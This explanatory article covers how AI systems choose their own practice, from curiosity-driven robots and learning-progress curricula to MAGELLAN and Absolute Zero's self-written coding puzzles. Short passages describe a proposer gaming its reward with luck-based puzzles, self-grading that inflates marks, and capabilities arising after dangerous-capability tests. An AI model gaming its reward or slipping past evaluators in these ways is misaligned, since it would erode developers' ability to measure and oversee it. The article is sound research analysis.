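# Testing whether AI models can direct their own learning

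## What it means for a model to choose its own practice

In self-directed skill acquisition, an AI system improves at something by deciding for itself what to practise, without a human-written syllabus. In most machine learning, people collect the problems, put them in order and choose when training ends. Researchers have begun to hand parts of that work to the systems. Some language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text) pick their next exercises from a large stock. Others also write the exercises, as Absolute Zero does with coding problems. Some agents, which are language models with tools and the freedom to act over many steps, now run a whole training process with little human direction.

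Self-improvement is appealing partly because expert-written training data is expensive and, as Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, human feedback may carry too little information once a model has reached human level in a subject. Their definition of self-improvement is loose. It allows outside teacher models and outside judges, provided that the loop runs without people once it has started. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), lists self-refine, self-correct, self-reward and self-play among other terms, and argues that the terms have multiplied faster than the ideas. "Self-improving" can describe both a model that rereads its draft and fixes an error and an agent that rewrites its own code, though the two have little in common. The label therefore doesn't show which decisions the model made itself.

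### Training on answers that a program can check

Many of the experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant way to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers give a problem to a model that has already learned from text, and the model writes an attempt. A program checks the result, either by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the model's code against tests. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The method scales well in mathematics and programming because nobody has to read the attempts, but it scales badly in areas like fiction, where a program can't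 reliably check the result.

A single reward of 1 means little without something to compare it with. In group relative policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, the model therefore makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training pushes the model towards the two attempts that worked and away from the other six. Now suppose all eight fail. The average is 0, every attempt sits exactly on it, and every advantage is 0. The rewards push the weights nowhere. If all eight succeed the average is 1 and the same thing happens. (Implementations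 add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

The chance that a group of eight attempts is mixed depends on p, the model's chance of solving the problem on one attempt. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula, which for eight attempts is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. At p = 50%, the group is mixed more than 99% of the time. This falls to 57% at p = 10%, and to under 8% at p = 1% or 99%. Which problems are useful also changes during training. When Zhou and colleagues trained a small Mistral model, all-wrong groups dominated the early stages, and all-correct groups became more common as the model improved. A fixed list of problems therefore includes some that are too hard at the start and some that are too easy by the end, so a learner can benefit from choosing its problems well.

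A model learns nothing from such tasks only when it attempts them unaided and its attempts are marked just right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues send groups of attempts that all received the same mark to a second model, which compares the reasoning in them to recover a training signal. Xia and colleagues train a helper model to write hints for problems on which every attempt failed, until some attempts succeed. Whether a model can learn from a problem therefore depends on the model and the help available as well as on the problem.

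Pass@k, a measure used throughout this field, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 is the average success rate, as *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) notes, while larger values of k detect answers that the model can reach but seldom does. In the earlier example of eight attempts with two successes, pass@1 is 25%. There are 70 ways to draw four attempts from the eight, and 15 of them miss both correct ones, so pass@4 is 55/70, or 79%.

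The measure matters because training can raise pass@1 just by making a model more reliable at what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues this, reporting that base models, before any reinforcement learning, already produced correct answers when allowed 128 or 1,024 tries. By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training raised pass@256 more consistently when a teacher gave targeted help on a few problems at the edge of the model's ability, so the dispute is partly about which problems a model trains on.

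### Curricula, proposers and solvers

A curriculum is the set of tasks a system trains on and their order. People can write one in advance, as a school does, or the learner can shape it during training. Selecting from existing problems is very different from designing new ones. A learner that designs problems can go beyond those people have supplied, which a learner that only selects cannot do, but its problems may turn out to be trivial, impossible or nonsensical. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026), a theoretical paper, leaves the design of new problems to a sequel.

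A system that supplies its own practice tasks has a proposer, which writes or picks the tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. (Papers also call the proposer a teacher, conjecturer, challenger or generator.) One model can play both parts in turn, or two models can split them. The proposer usually learns too, so it needs its own reward. Giving it points whenever the solver succeeds favors easy problems, and giving it points whenever the solver fails favors impossible ones. The eight-attempt arithmetic suggests rewarding problems that the solver sometimes gets right, and many designs start from there.

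### Five decisions

Proposing tasks is only one of the decisions in a course of practice. Consider a pupil preparing for a piano exam.

| Decision | What it settles | Who makes it for the pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The skill that practice should improve | The exam board |
| Tasks | What to work on next | The pupil, who picks the bars to practise each evening |
| Grading | Whether an attempt was good | The examiner |
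| Training method | How practice turns into skill | The teacher, who prescribes slow playing with separate hands |
| Stopping point | When to end | The pupil, who shuts the lid when the passage sounds right |

The pupil controls two of the five decisions. She may be very good at choosing which bars to practise and still have no say in what counts as playing them well. Grading needs the closest scrutiny, because if she marked her own playing, her marks could rise whether she was playing better or just marking more leniently.

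AI systems differ in which parts of their own learning they control. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that changes both its own weights and its scaffold, the prompts and code around the model that handle tools and retries. It has wide control over the method, but people supply the task description and an automatic checker, so it has no control over the goal or the grading. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals. They adapted an alchemy game from cognitive science in which the player chooses one of six potions on each turn and guesses its recipe. The rules fix the grading and end the game after 144 turns. The 175 human players explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the five models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either found one recipe and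 kept repeating it or did surprisingly badly.

That experiment ended with a surprise test on every potion, because a player who repeats one solved recipe gets a perfect score during play but learns almost nothing. Scores on self-chosen tasks are poor evidence of learning, since the chooser can always pick something easy.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides the handover into levels, from L0 to L4. At L0, people judge each attempt. The next levels introduce, in order, reusable checkers that replace those judgements, rewards that need no human evaluation, and tasks and environments that people did not design. L4 is an idealised loop in which model, rewards, tasks and environments all develop together. The levels help show what people still supply, but real systems do not have to move through them in order. A model can write all its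 own problems while a human-made checker does all the marking, so it is better to consider the five decisions separately.

### Metacognitive learning

Psychologists call thinking about one's own thinking metacognition. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) apply the idea to machines in *Position*, a paper on what self-improving agents need. They define metacognitive learning as a continuous process with three parts: knowledge, planning and evaluation. Knowledge covers the agent's own abilities, the demands of the tasks and the available ways to learn. In planning, the agent uses this knowledge to decide what to learn and how. In evaluation, it tracks its progress, judges whether the practice is working and revises the plan. This is different from marking an answer right or wrong.

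Liu and van der Schaar's definition deliberately leaves open who does all this. They call the metacognition intrinsic if the agent does it, and extrinsic if people have built it in as a fixed procedure. Because people program every agent, including one they instruct to reflect on its learning, they base the distinction on who makes the decisions during learning. By that standard STaR, a 2022 method in which a model trains on its own successful reasoning, is largely extrinsic, because the model produces the practice material but does not assess its abilities, plan its learning or change course.

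They argue for the intrinsic kind on two grounds. A fixed procedure that works for reasoning problems may fail when the agent moves to another domain, and a procedure that suits a weak learner may hold back a strong one. But they favour sharing control, for instance with people setting goals and limits and the agent managing its learning within them, because a fully autonomous learner could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values. Their case studies suggest that agents with more intrinsic control make more sustained progress. They concede that this observation is preliminary and needs systematic study. This caveat is important because the agents differ in many ways other than who did the planning.

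### Dangerous capability evaluations

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something seriously harmful, whether or not it is inclined to. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, separated this from alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model tends to use its abilities for harm. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities includes hacking, deception, weapons acquisition and AI development, the last of which covers adapting existing models to perform better on risky tasks. The list has no separate entry for directing one's own learning. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts even an impressive skill as a dangerous capability only if it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Many developers have tied evaluation results to if-then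 commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as promises to take specified measures once a model crosses a set threshold. The more serious error in these tests is a false negative, in which testers miss a dangerous ability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside testers risk this error when they have only days and can see only a model's outputs. Self-directed learning would add another way to miss a dangerous ability, since a model might lack a skill during the test and acquire it afterwards.

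### How much did the choosing contribute?

When a model's score rises after it practises on tasks it chose, the rise alone does not show how much the choice contributed, because training can raise scores for reasons unrelated to the tasks. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues trained a version of the open model OLMo 2 on questions made of random tokens and assigned rewards at random. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. The practice questions were gibberish in both conditions, so the gain must have come from abilities the model already had, which the instruction helped to bring out.

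The starting point matters just as much. Mao and colleagues took two checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of its training) that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After the same training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% at best and the other 55%. If the second had also picked its own exercises, researchers might well have credited those choices for its higher score.

Such cases lack a comparison. For the piano pupil, it would be the same number of hours spent on bars drawn at random from the same piece. For a model, it is training on tasks drawn at random from the same pool, with the same amount of compute. The choice effect is the gain from chosen practice minus the gain from random practice. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a curriculum ordered by people. On logic puzzles, the untrained model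 averaged 31.0%. Training raised the average to 41.2% when easy and hard puzzles were mixed, and to 44.8% when the easy ones came first. Of the 13.8 points gained, about 10 came from training at all and 3.6 from the order.

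## Agents that practise where they improve fastest, from early robots to MAGELLAN

An agent that picks its own tasks needs a way to tell useful practice from wasted practice. One long-standing rule is to practise most on the tasks where performance has recently changed most. This change in performance is called learning progress. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea back to 1991. Roboticists took it up in the 2000s, and MAGELLAN, a system from 2025, applies it to an agent built on a language model.

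Suppose an agent has three tasks. It measures its progress on each by comparing its success rate over the last hundred attempts with its rate over the hundred before. It spends 30% of its practice on tasks drawn at random, 10% on each, so that it keeps checking all of them. It divides the other 70% among the tasks in proportion to its progress on each.

| Task | Earlier success | Recent success | Progress | Share of practice |
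|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 10% |
| Improving | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 80% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 10% |

When the middle task levels off, its progress falls towards zero and the agent moves on to something else.

Neural networks often lose old skills while they train on new ones. Suppose the success rate on the mastered task drops from 95% to 90%. If practice depended only on improvement, this drop would not increase the task's share, so many systems use absolute learning progress, which is the size of the change in either direction. The mastered task has changed by 5 points and the improving task by 20, so the mastered task's share of practice rises to 24%, the improving task gets 66%, and the impossible task stays at 10%.

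### The noise trap

An agent that practised most where it failed most could waste much of its time on tasks it can't learn. The recent failure rates in the table are 5%, 50% and 100%, so an agent that divided its practice in proportion to failure would spend 65% of it on the impossible task. That share would grow as it mastered the other two.

Some early designs for self-directed robots had them learn to predict what their sensors would register after each action, and go wherever their predictions were worst. Such a robot can get stuck on something it can never learn to predict. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the problem with a television that shows only static. The robot would face the screen for hours and learn nothing. A rule that rewards novelty fails in the same way, because every frame of static is new.

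Learning progress avoids this problem, since predictions of static never improve. But the robot has to compare its errors in similar situations, as Oudeyer and colleagues have it do. If it compared its current errors with those from a moment ago, it would register progress each time it shut its eyes, because it predicts static badly and darkness perfectly. When it instead compares its predictions with eyes closed to those from the last time its eyes were closed, it finds no change.

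Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, does this by sorting the robot's experiences into regions. It starts with one region and splits any region that collects too many examples, placing the cut so that outcomes vary as little as possible within each half. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors, from which the algorithm computes:

progress = average earlier error − average recent error

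Before each move the robot considers a set of possible actions, looks up the region each belongs to, and usually takes the action whose region shows the most progress. The rest of the time it acts at random.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, tested the algorithm on a simulated two-wheeled robot that shared a room with a toy. The robot chose its wheel speeds and the pitch of a sound, and learned to predict its distance from the toy. Some pitches made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. Others made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on the wheel speeds and took longer to learn. The rest made the toy move randomly. The robot tried everything for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the easy pitches, and later switched to the harder but still learnable ones. It largely avoided the random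 ones.

In 100 repetitions, the robot learned the harder pitches about 2.6 times faster than one that acted at random, and ended with slightly better predictions. This comes close to measuring a choice effect, because only the way of choosing actions differed. The advantage came late. The random robot was ahead at first because a third of its actions fell on the harder pitches while the other robot practised the easy ones. The test covered only the harder pitches, which the researchers knew were the part worth learning.

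The Playground Experiment ran the same method on a physical robot. The researchers put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy to bite and one to bash. The robot first moved at random, then mostly looked around, then bit and bashed without aiming at anything. Later it turned to the toys but mixed up which to bite and which to bash, and finally it matched them. At some points it made the right movement towards the right toy 30 times as often as it would have by acting at random. The researchers had not programmed biting or bashing a toy as a task, but they had supplied the three basic movements (turning the head, bashing and biting) and the sensors that registered a toy in view, in the mouth or swinging.

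### Choosing goals instead of actions

These robots chose actions to predict the results. In goal exploration, an agent first chooses a result and then looks for an action that achieves it. Failed attempts can still be useful. A robot that tries to push a ball right but pushes it left has learned something about pushing balls left.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017), Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer gave a robot arm two joysticks. One controlled a second robot, which could hit a ball, and the ball's movement changed a light and a sound. Each goal was a path for one object to follow. An engineer had defined 15 kinds of goal, one for each object, and eight were useless because the robot could not control those objects.

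The researchers compared several ways of choosing goals. One version of the robot picked kinds of goal by learning progress, and another picked them at random. A third aimed only at the ball, and a fourth followed a sequence the researchers had designed, from the hand to the joysticks and on to the sound. As a control, another version moved at random with no goals.

The learning-progress and random-goal versions explored about equally well, and much better than the rest. Only they discovered the light and the sound. The ball-only version did no better than random movement, because it kept aiming at the ball before it could work the joysticks. The hand-designed sequence worked in some trials but failed in others, when the schedule moved on before the robot had found the next object. Having many goals clearly helped, because reaching for one object often moved another. When the robot aimed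 at the left joystick, it hit the right one about 5% of the time, while random movement almost never did. Choosing among goals by learning progress had no visible benefit. With three trials of each version, a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed, but the result is a reason not to credit the selection rule with everything a self-directed robot learns.

### A teacher that follows the learning curve

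Matiisen and colleagues separated the chooser from the learner. In their design a teacher program picks a task from a fixed list, a student model trains on it, and the teacher records how much the student's score changed. They treated the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines: a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must keep trying them while favouring the best. Here the payout is the change in score. In its simplest form the teacher keeps a running estimate for each task:

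new estimate = α × latest change + (1 − α) × old estimate

With α at 0.2, an old estimate of 5 points and a latest change of 15 give a new estimate of 7. The rewards change as the student learns, so α must be large enough for old results to fade. Using the absolute value of the estimate improved almost every version of the teacher, which is evidence that detecting forgetting matters in practice.

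Results against random choice varied by experiment. The teachers beat both random choice and the best hand-made curriculum on adding two numbers of up to nine digits, where the tasks differed only in maximum length. When the lengths of the two numbers varied separately, random choice was competitive and the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat. In Minecraft, the student had to cross a series of rooms with walls and lava between them. It made no progress when trained only on the hardest maze, and slow progress on a random mix of five mazes. It learned about ten times faster when the teacher chose the mazes than with the random mix, roughly matching a hand-tuned curriculum. Choosing by learning progress seems to help most when the final task is out of reach at the start and easier tasks lead up to it.

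Choosing tasks by recent progress can also go badly wrong, because past progress can be a poor guide to what the agent will learn next. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) examines one run in which a teacher of this kind trained an agent on puzzles of increasing difficulty. Early on, before the agent had scored at all on the easiest puzzle, 66% of its training went to two much harder ones. Around step 500,000, 90% went to puzzles it had already learned.

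### Tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard

Another early rule looks at how difficult a task is now. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, split an agent into two parts, Alice and Bob. Alice is the proposer. It sets a task by doing it, taking a series of actions and then stopping. Bob, the solver, must either undo what Alice did or start again from the same point and repeat it. Their rewards, apart from a scaling factor, are:

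Bob's reward = −(Bob's time)

Alice's reward = Bob's time − Alice's time, or 0 if that is negative

If Bob fails, the formula counts all the time left in the episode as Bob's. In an episode of 80 steps, if Alice needs 5 steps and Bob finishes in 12, Alice earns 7. If Bob fails instead, Bob's time counts as 75 and Alice earns 70. If Alice spends 30 steps on a task that Bob fails, Bob's time counts as 50 and Alice earns only 20. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob can't yet do, and must find a new one once Bob has learned it.

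Alice is rewarded when Bob fails, but it can't set impossible tasks because it has to carry out each one itself. The method works only if the environment can be reset or actions in it can be reversed, which rules out many real tasks, such as sending emails.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tested a version in which Alice acted at random, which shows how much Alice's choices matter. In a small maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door, the random Alice never involved more than one object in a task. The Alice that learned set tasks with one object, then two, then three, and the agent mastered the final task much faster. In a simpler corridor world, the random Alice helped Bob at first but later limited his progress, because he never had to make a long trip. These comparisons are fairer than those with agents trained only on the final task, since most of the paper's graphs don't count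 the practice between Alice and Bob.

The benefit also depended on how people set up the practice world. In the final task, the light was always off at the start and Bob had to switch it on. In the version where Bob reversed Alice's actions, practice helped most if the light was usually on at the start, because Alice would then switch it off and Bob would learn to switch it on. When the light was usually off at the start, Bob learned to switch it off instead.

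Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set the difficulty of the goals directly. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach any point in an open space or a U-shaped maze. A goal was suitable if the robot reached it between 10% and 90% of the time. One neural network learned to recognise suitable goals, and another learned to propose points that the first classified as suitable. A third of the goals in each round came from earlier rounds, to prevent forgetting.

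The robot learned faster this way than with random goals, many of which were impossible or far beyond its ability, and faster than with an adapted version of Alice and Bob. Learning slowed when the researchers trained the proposing network on every goal the robot had tried, suitable or not, so the difficulty filter contributed to the gain. The filter was still crude. Only about 20% of the practice goals were of suitable difficulty at any time, and because the robot made at most four attempts at most goals, "between 10% and 90%" usually meant only that it had succeeded at least once and failed at least once.

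Florensa and colleagues also tried choosing goals by learning progress, and the robot learned at a very similar rate. That makes sense for walking, where a goal the robot sometimes reaches is usually one it is getting better at. But the two rules lead to different choices when success depends on luck. An agent that guesses coin tosses is right half the time and never improves. It would keep guessing indefinitely under the difficulty rule, but would drop the task if it followed learning progress, provided it had made enough attempts for chance swings not to look like progress. Intermediate difficulty is easier to measure because it doesn't require an earlier measurement for comparison. The learnability reward used with some language models builds on intermediate difficulty.

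### MAGELLAN

Measuring progress is easy with three tasks but very hard with thousands. With 25,000 goals, testing an agent once on each goal after every 1,000 practice episodes would take 25 test episodes per practice episode. The agent could instead estimate its progress from its practice results, but these wouldn't cover goals it hadn't tried. Experts could also sort the goals into groups and track progress on each group, but they would need to know in advance which goals belong together.

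Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, a team that includes Oudeyer, had the agent learn to predict its own success. The agent was Flan-T5, a language model with 248 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A second copy of the model, with a small network on top, read a description of a goal and the current scene and estimated the agent's chance of success. It learned from the agent's 5,000 most recent attempts, each marked as a success or a failure. The system also stored older versions of this estimator. To measure progress on a goal, it put the same goal to the newest version and the oldest stored one:

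absolute learning progress = |success predicted now − success predicted by the older version|

The agent then chose goals in proportion to this number. At first all its choices were random, but the random share fell to 20% during training. Because the estimator is a language model, an attempt at growing carrots can change its prediction for growing tomatoes, even if the agent has never tried to grow them.

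For the test, the researchers built a text world called Little-Zoo. A goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a list of the objects present. The agent grows a plant by bringing water to a seed, a herbivore by feeding the plant to a baby herbivore, and a carnivore by feeding the grown herbivore to a baby carnivore. Grasping an object takes at least 2 actions, growing a plant 4, a herbivore 7 and a carnivore 10. Many goals are impossible because a needed object is missing, such as the water that all growth depends on, and the agent has to work out which goals these are.

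The researchers sampled 25,000 of the full world's about 20 million goals for the main experiment. Of these, 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping, 3.2% involved plants and 0.7% involved herbivores. Only 0.1%, a few dozen goals, involved carnivores.

Gaven and colleagues compared four ways of choosing goals, with 500,000 practice episodes and eight runs for each. The first chose at random. The second tracked progress on each goal separately, using only the agent's attempts at that goal. The third tracked progress in groups defined by experts, who also put all the impossible goals in a separate group. The fourth, MAGELLAN, was the only method without expert groups that reached 90% success on all four kinds of possible goal. The agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. It tended to get stuck on one kind of goal before moving to the next, while MAGELLAN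 began practising herbivore goals soon after it started on plant goals.

The version with expert groups still learned faster because of how it chose random goals. It drew from five groups with equal probability, so only 20% of its random goals were impossible. MAGELLAN drew from the whole pool, so 80% of its random goals were impossible. Random choice made up a fifth of late practice, so 16% of MAGELLAN's late practice went to randomly chosen impossible goals, compared with 4% for the expert version.

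MAGELLAN's advantage over random choice is effectively a choice effect, since both agents practised on the same pool for the same number of episodes, although MAGELLAN used extra compute to train its estimator. The design of the pool favoured MAGELLAN. The researchers filled it with impossible goals partly to make random choice inefficient, and a random learner would waste less time in a pool of mostly useful exercises. They also made the pool easier than the full world, where 92% of goals are impossible, because finding useful goals there would have taken too long. Even a good selection rule therefore needs a pool where learnable goals are common enough to find by chance.

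The next test was whether the estimator could predict the agent's success on goals it had never practised. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual success on those goals, in percentage points.

| Kind of goal | MAGELLAN | Each goal separately | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| Grow plant | 5 | 78 | 3 |
| Grow herbivore | 8 | 34 | 6 |
| Grow carnivore | 30 | 0 | 28 |
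| Average | 11 | 53 | 9 |

The zero in the middle column is a coincidence, because that method predicts failure on every unseen goal and its agent always failed at carnivores. MAGELLAN was nearly as accurate as the expert groups but overestimated how well the agent's skill with carnivores would carry over to new cases. By the end of training, its internal representation grouped impossible goals partly by which ingredient was missing, which suggests that it had learned some of the rules of the world. This depended on training the language model inside the estimator further. When the researchers froze that model, the agent got no further than growing plants.

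Finally, Gaven and colleagues stopped one MAGELLAN-trained agent at ten points in its training and replaced all its goals with ones it had never seen. From each point, they continued training for 50,000 episodes with each of the four methods. At the first point, the agent had mastered grasping and plants and was making no progress on anything else. MAGELLAN's predictions therefore gave it no guidance, and the method using expert groups found new learnable goals sooner. At a later point, the agent was learning carnivores. MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals like the old ones, and the agent kept learning about as well as it did with the expert groups. Later still, when the agent had learned most skills, random choice and goal-by-goal tracking made it worse, and it did not recover within the 50,000 episodes. However, the new goals all came from the same four families, so the experiment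 doesn't show what MAGELLAN would do with a new kind of skill.

### Who decided what

People made most of the five decisions in MAGELLAN. They set the goal, high success across the zoo, and defined all the smaller goals the agent could choose from. The agent could decide to practise growing lions but could not invent an exercise outside that set. A program checked each attempt, so the agent had no influence over the grading. People also picked the training method and ended training after 500,000 episodes.

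The remaining decision, which tasks to practise, was shared between the agent and people. The agent estimated its own progress, but people had written the rule that turned those estimates into a choice. In Liu and van der Schaar's terms for metacognition, the agent acquired its own knowledge of its abilities, while the planning remained extrinsic. Alice had more freedom over tasks than MAGELLAN, since it could set anything it was able to do itself, but it too worked for a reward people had designed, in a world they had built.

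## A model that writes and solves its own coding problems

MAGELLAN could choose among thousands of goals, but people had defined all of them. A language model that can program has far more to choose from, because it can write new exercises and a computer can work out the answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Absolute Zero*, in which a single model writes coding puzzles, solves them and learns from both tasks, without any practice problems or answers written by people.

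### Three kinds of puzzle from one program

Each puzzle starts with a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. Suppose the program drops the even numbers from a list, multiplies the remaining numbers together and adds up the digits of the result. Given the list [5, 4, 7], it multiplies 5 by 7 to get 35 and returns 8.

| Puzzle | What the solver sees | What it must supply |
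|---|---|---|
| Find the output (deduction) | The program and [5, 4, 7] | 8 |
| Find the input (abduction) | The program and 8 | Any list that makes the program return 8, such as [17] |
| Find the program (induction) | Several inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also gives the right outputs for hidden inputs |

To make an output or input puzzle, the model reads six of its earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different, then writes a program and an input. To make a program puzzle, it takes a program it has already written and adds new inputs and a description.

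A Python interpreter then runs the program. The system discards the puzzle if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a banned module, or gives different results on two runs. Otherwise, the program's return value becomes the correct answer, so the model can set a question without knowing the answer. Python also checks the solver's answers, so the model never marks its own work. For an input puzzle, Python runs the program on the solver's list and compares the result with the target, which is why [17] counts as correct.

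The process started from one trivial program, which returns its input. Before training, the model used that example to write an initial set of puzzles.

### Paying the proposer for difficulty

The proposer earns a learnability reward, which depends on how often the solver succeeds:

proposer's reward = 0 if the solve rate is 0 or 1, otherwise 1 − solve rate

If the solver attempts the output puzzle above eight times and gets it right twice, the solve rate is 25% and the proposer earns 0.75. With one correct attempt the proposer would earn 0.875, and with seven it would earn 0.125. It earns nothing if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, and it receives a penalty if its proposal fails the Python checks.

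The solver gains one point for a correct answer and loses half a point for a wrong one. The proposer and solver share the same weights, so each training step changes how the model does both tasks. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of puzzle.

Zhao and colleagues describe the proposer's reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula pays most for a puzzle that only one attempt in eight solves. The proposer can't aim that precisely, because very hard puzzles usually defeat all eight attempts. If the solver has a probability p of success on each attempt, the average reward is:

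expected reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

This peaks at about 0.65 when p is about 26%, so the proposer does best with puzzles that the solver gets right about one time in four. It falls to just under 0.50 at p = 50% and to 0.07 at p = 1%.

Like other rules based on difficulty, this reward can favour puzzles that depend on luck. Suppose a program does a calculation too long for the model to follow, then returns one of four letters. A solver that guesses is right about a quarter of the time, so the puzzle earns nearly the maximum reward while teaching very little. The system blocks the simplest puzzles of this kind by requiring programs to give the same result on both runs and by banning modules for random numbers and for hashing, which scrambles data into codes that look random, but it can't block them all. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues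 that a sufficiently intelligent proposer could earn its reward while the solver learned nothing useful, and that one such strategy, which it calls tunnel vision, would also work in Absolute Zero.

### The scores

Zhao and colleagues trained several small open models for up to 500 steps and tested them on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall average gives coding and mathematics equal weight. In the table, 7B means 7 billion parameters, and "coder" marks models whose developers had already given them extra training on code.

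| Model | Average before | Average after | Coding gain | Mathematics gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42.1 | 50.1 | 2.8 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The 7B coder's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Its overall average was 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size trained on curated problems. That model had started from the ordinary 7B version rather than the coder, so the gap doesn't show that self-written puzzles are better than curated ones.

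A fairer comparison trains the same model on different problems. The ordinary 7B model scored 46.8 after practising on its own puzzles, 46.3 after training on 8,500 human-written mathematics problems, and 48.6 after training on 57,000 mathematics and science problems. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 19.2 with its own puzzles and 20.5 with human-written problems. Self-written puzzles were therefore about as useful as human-written ones on one model and somewhat less useful on the other. The Llama version also produced some worrying reasoning during training.

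The overall gain of the coder models grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3B to 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B. All of this growth came from mathematics, since the coding gain was no larger at 14B than at 3B. The trend was much weaker in the ordinary models, which gained 7.0 points at 7B and 8.0 at 14B. One possible explanation is that the 14B coder had more mathematical ability that its initial scores didn't reflect. It started below the 7B coder in mathematics, at 20.2, and finished above it, at 43.0. Mao and colleagues had brought out such hidden ability with gibberish questions. Zhao and colleagues report no control with meaningless puzzles, so it is hard to know how much of the mathematics gain came from what the model learned from the puzzles.

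### What training the proposer added

Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using the ordinary 7B model.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| No training at all | 39.8 |
| Output puzzles only | 43.3 |
| Output and input puzzles, no program puzzles | 43.8 |
| All puzzles, but the proposer sees no earlier examples | 43.8 |
| All puzzles, but no training for the proposer role | 45.4 |
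| Full system | 46.8 |

Without any reward for good proposals, the model still gained 5.6 of the 7.0 points. Learning what to propose added only the other 1.4 points, while using all three kinds of puzzle instead of one added 3.5. People chose the kinds of puzzle, and on these figures that choice mattered more than anything the proposer learned.

Each version appears to have had only one run, so the 1.4-point difference could be noise. The proposer that wasn't trained to propose also changed over time, because it shared weights with the solver, which was learning. It still wrote its own puzzles, so the difference measures only the value of *learning* to choose puzzles. Measuring the full effect of choosing puzzles would require a comparison with randomly drawn ones.

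*CompassPlay* (2026), which proposes a different reward for proposers, repeats the comparison on the 7B coder with another set of benchmarks. It reports three runs with Absolute Zero's reward and one without it.

| Version | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver training only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Solver and proposer training | 56.9 | 47.7 |

The two trained versions used almost the same amount of computing time. Training the proposer helped a little with coding, where the three runs typically differed by less than a point, but made no difference to mathematics. So the most striking result in Absolute Zero, that practice on code improves a model's mathematics, doesn't seem to depend on the proposer learning which problems to choose.

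Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two jobs may interfere with each other when a model learns both at once. They also tried to improve the proposer, without much success. Extra rewards for complicated or varied programs made no significant difference. When they asked the model to build new programs out of old ones, it often wrote a program that just returned the old one's result. Starting from problems on LeetCode, a website for programming practice, improved coding scores early on, but they levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores ended lower.

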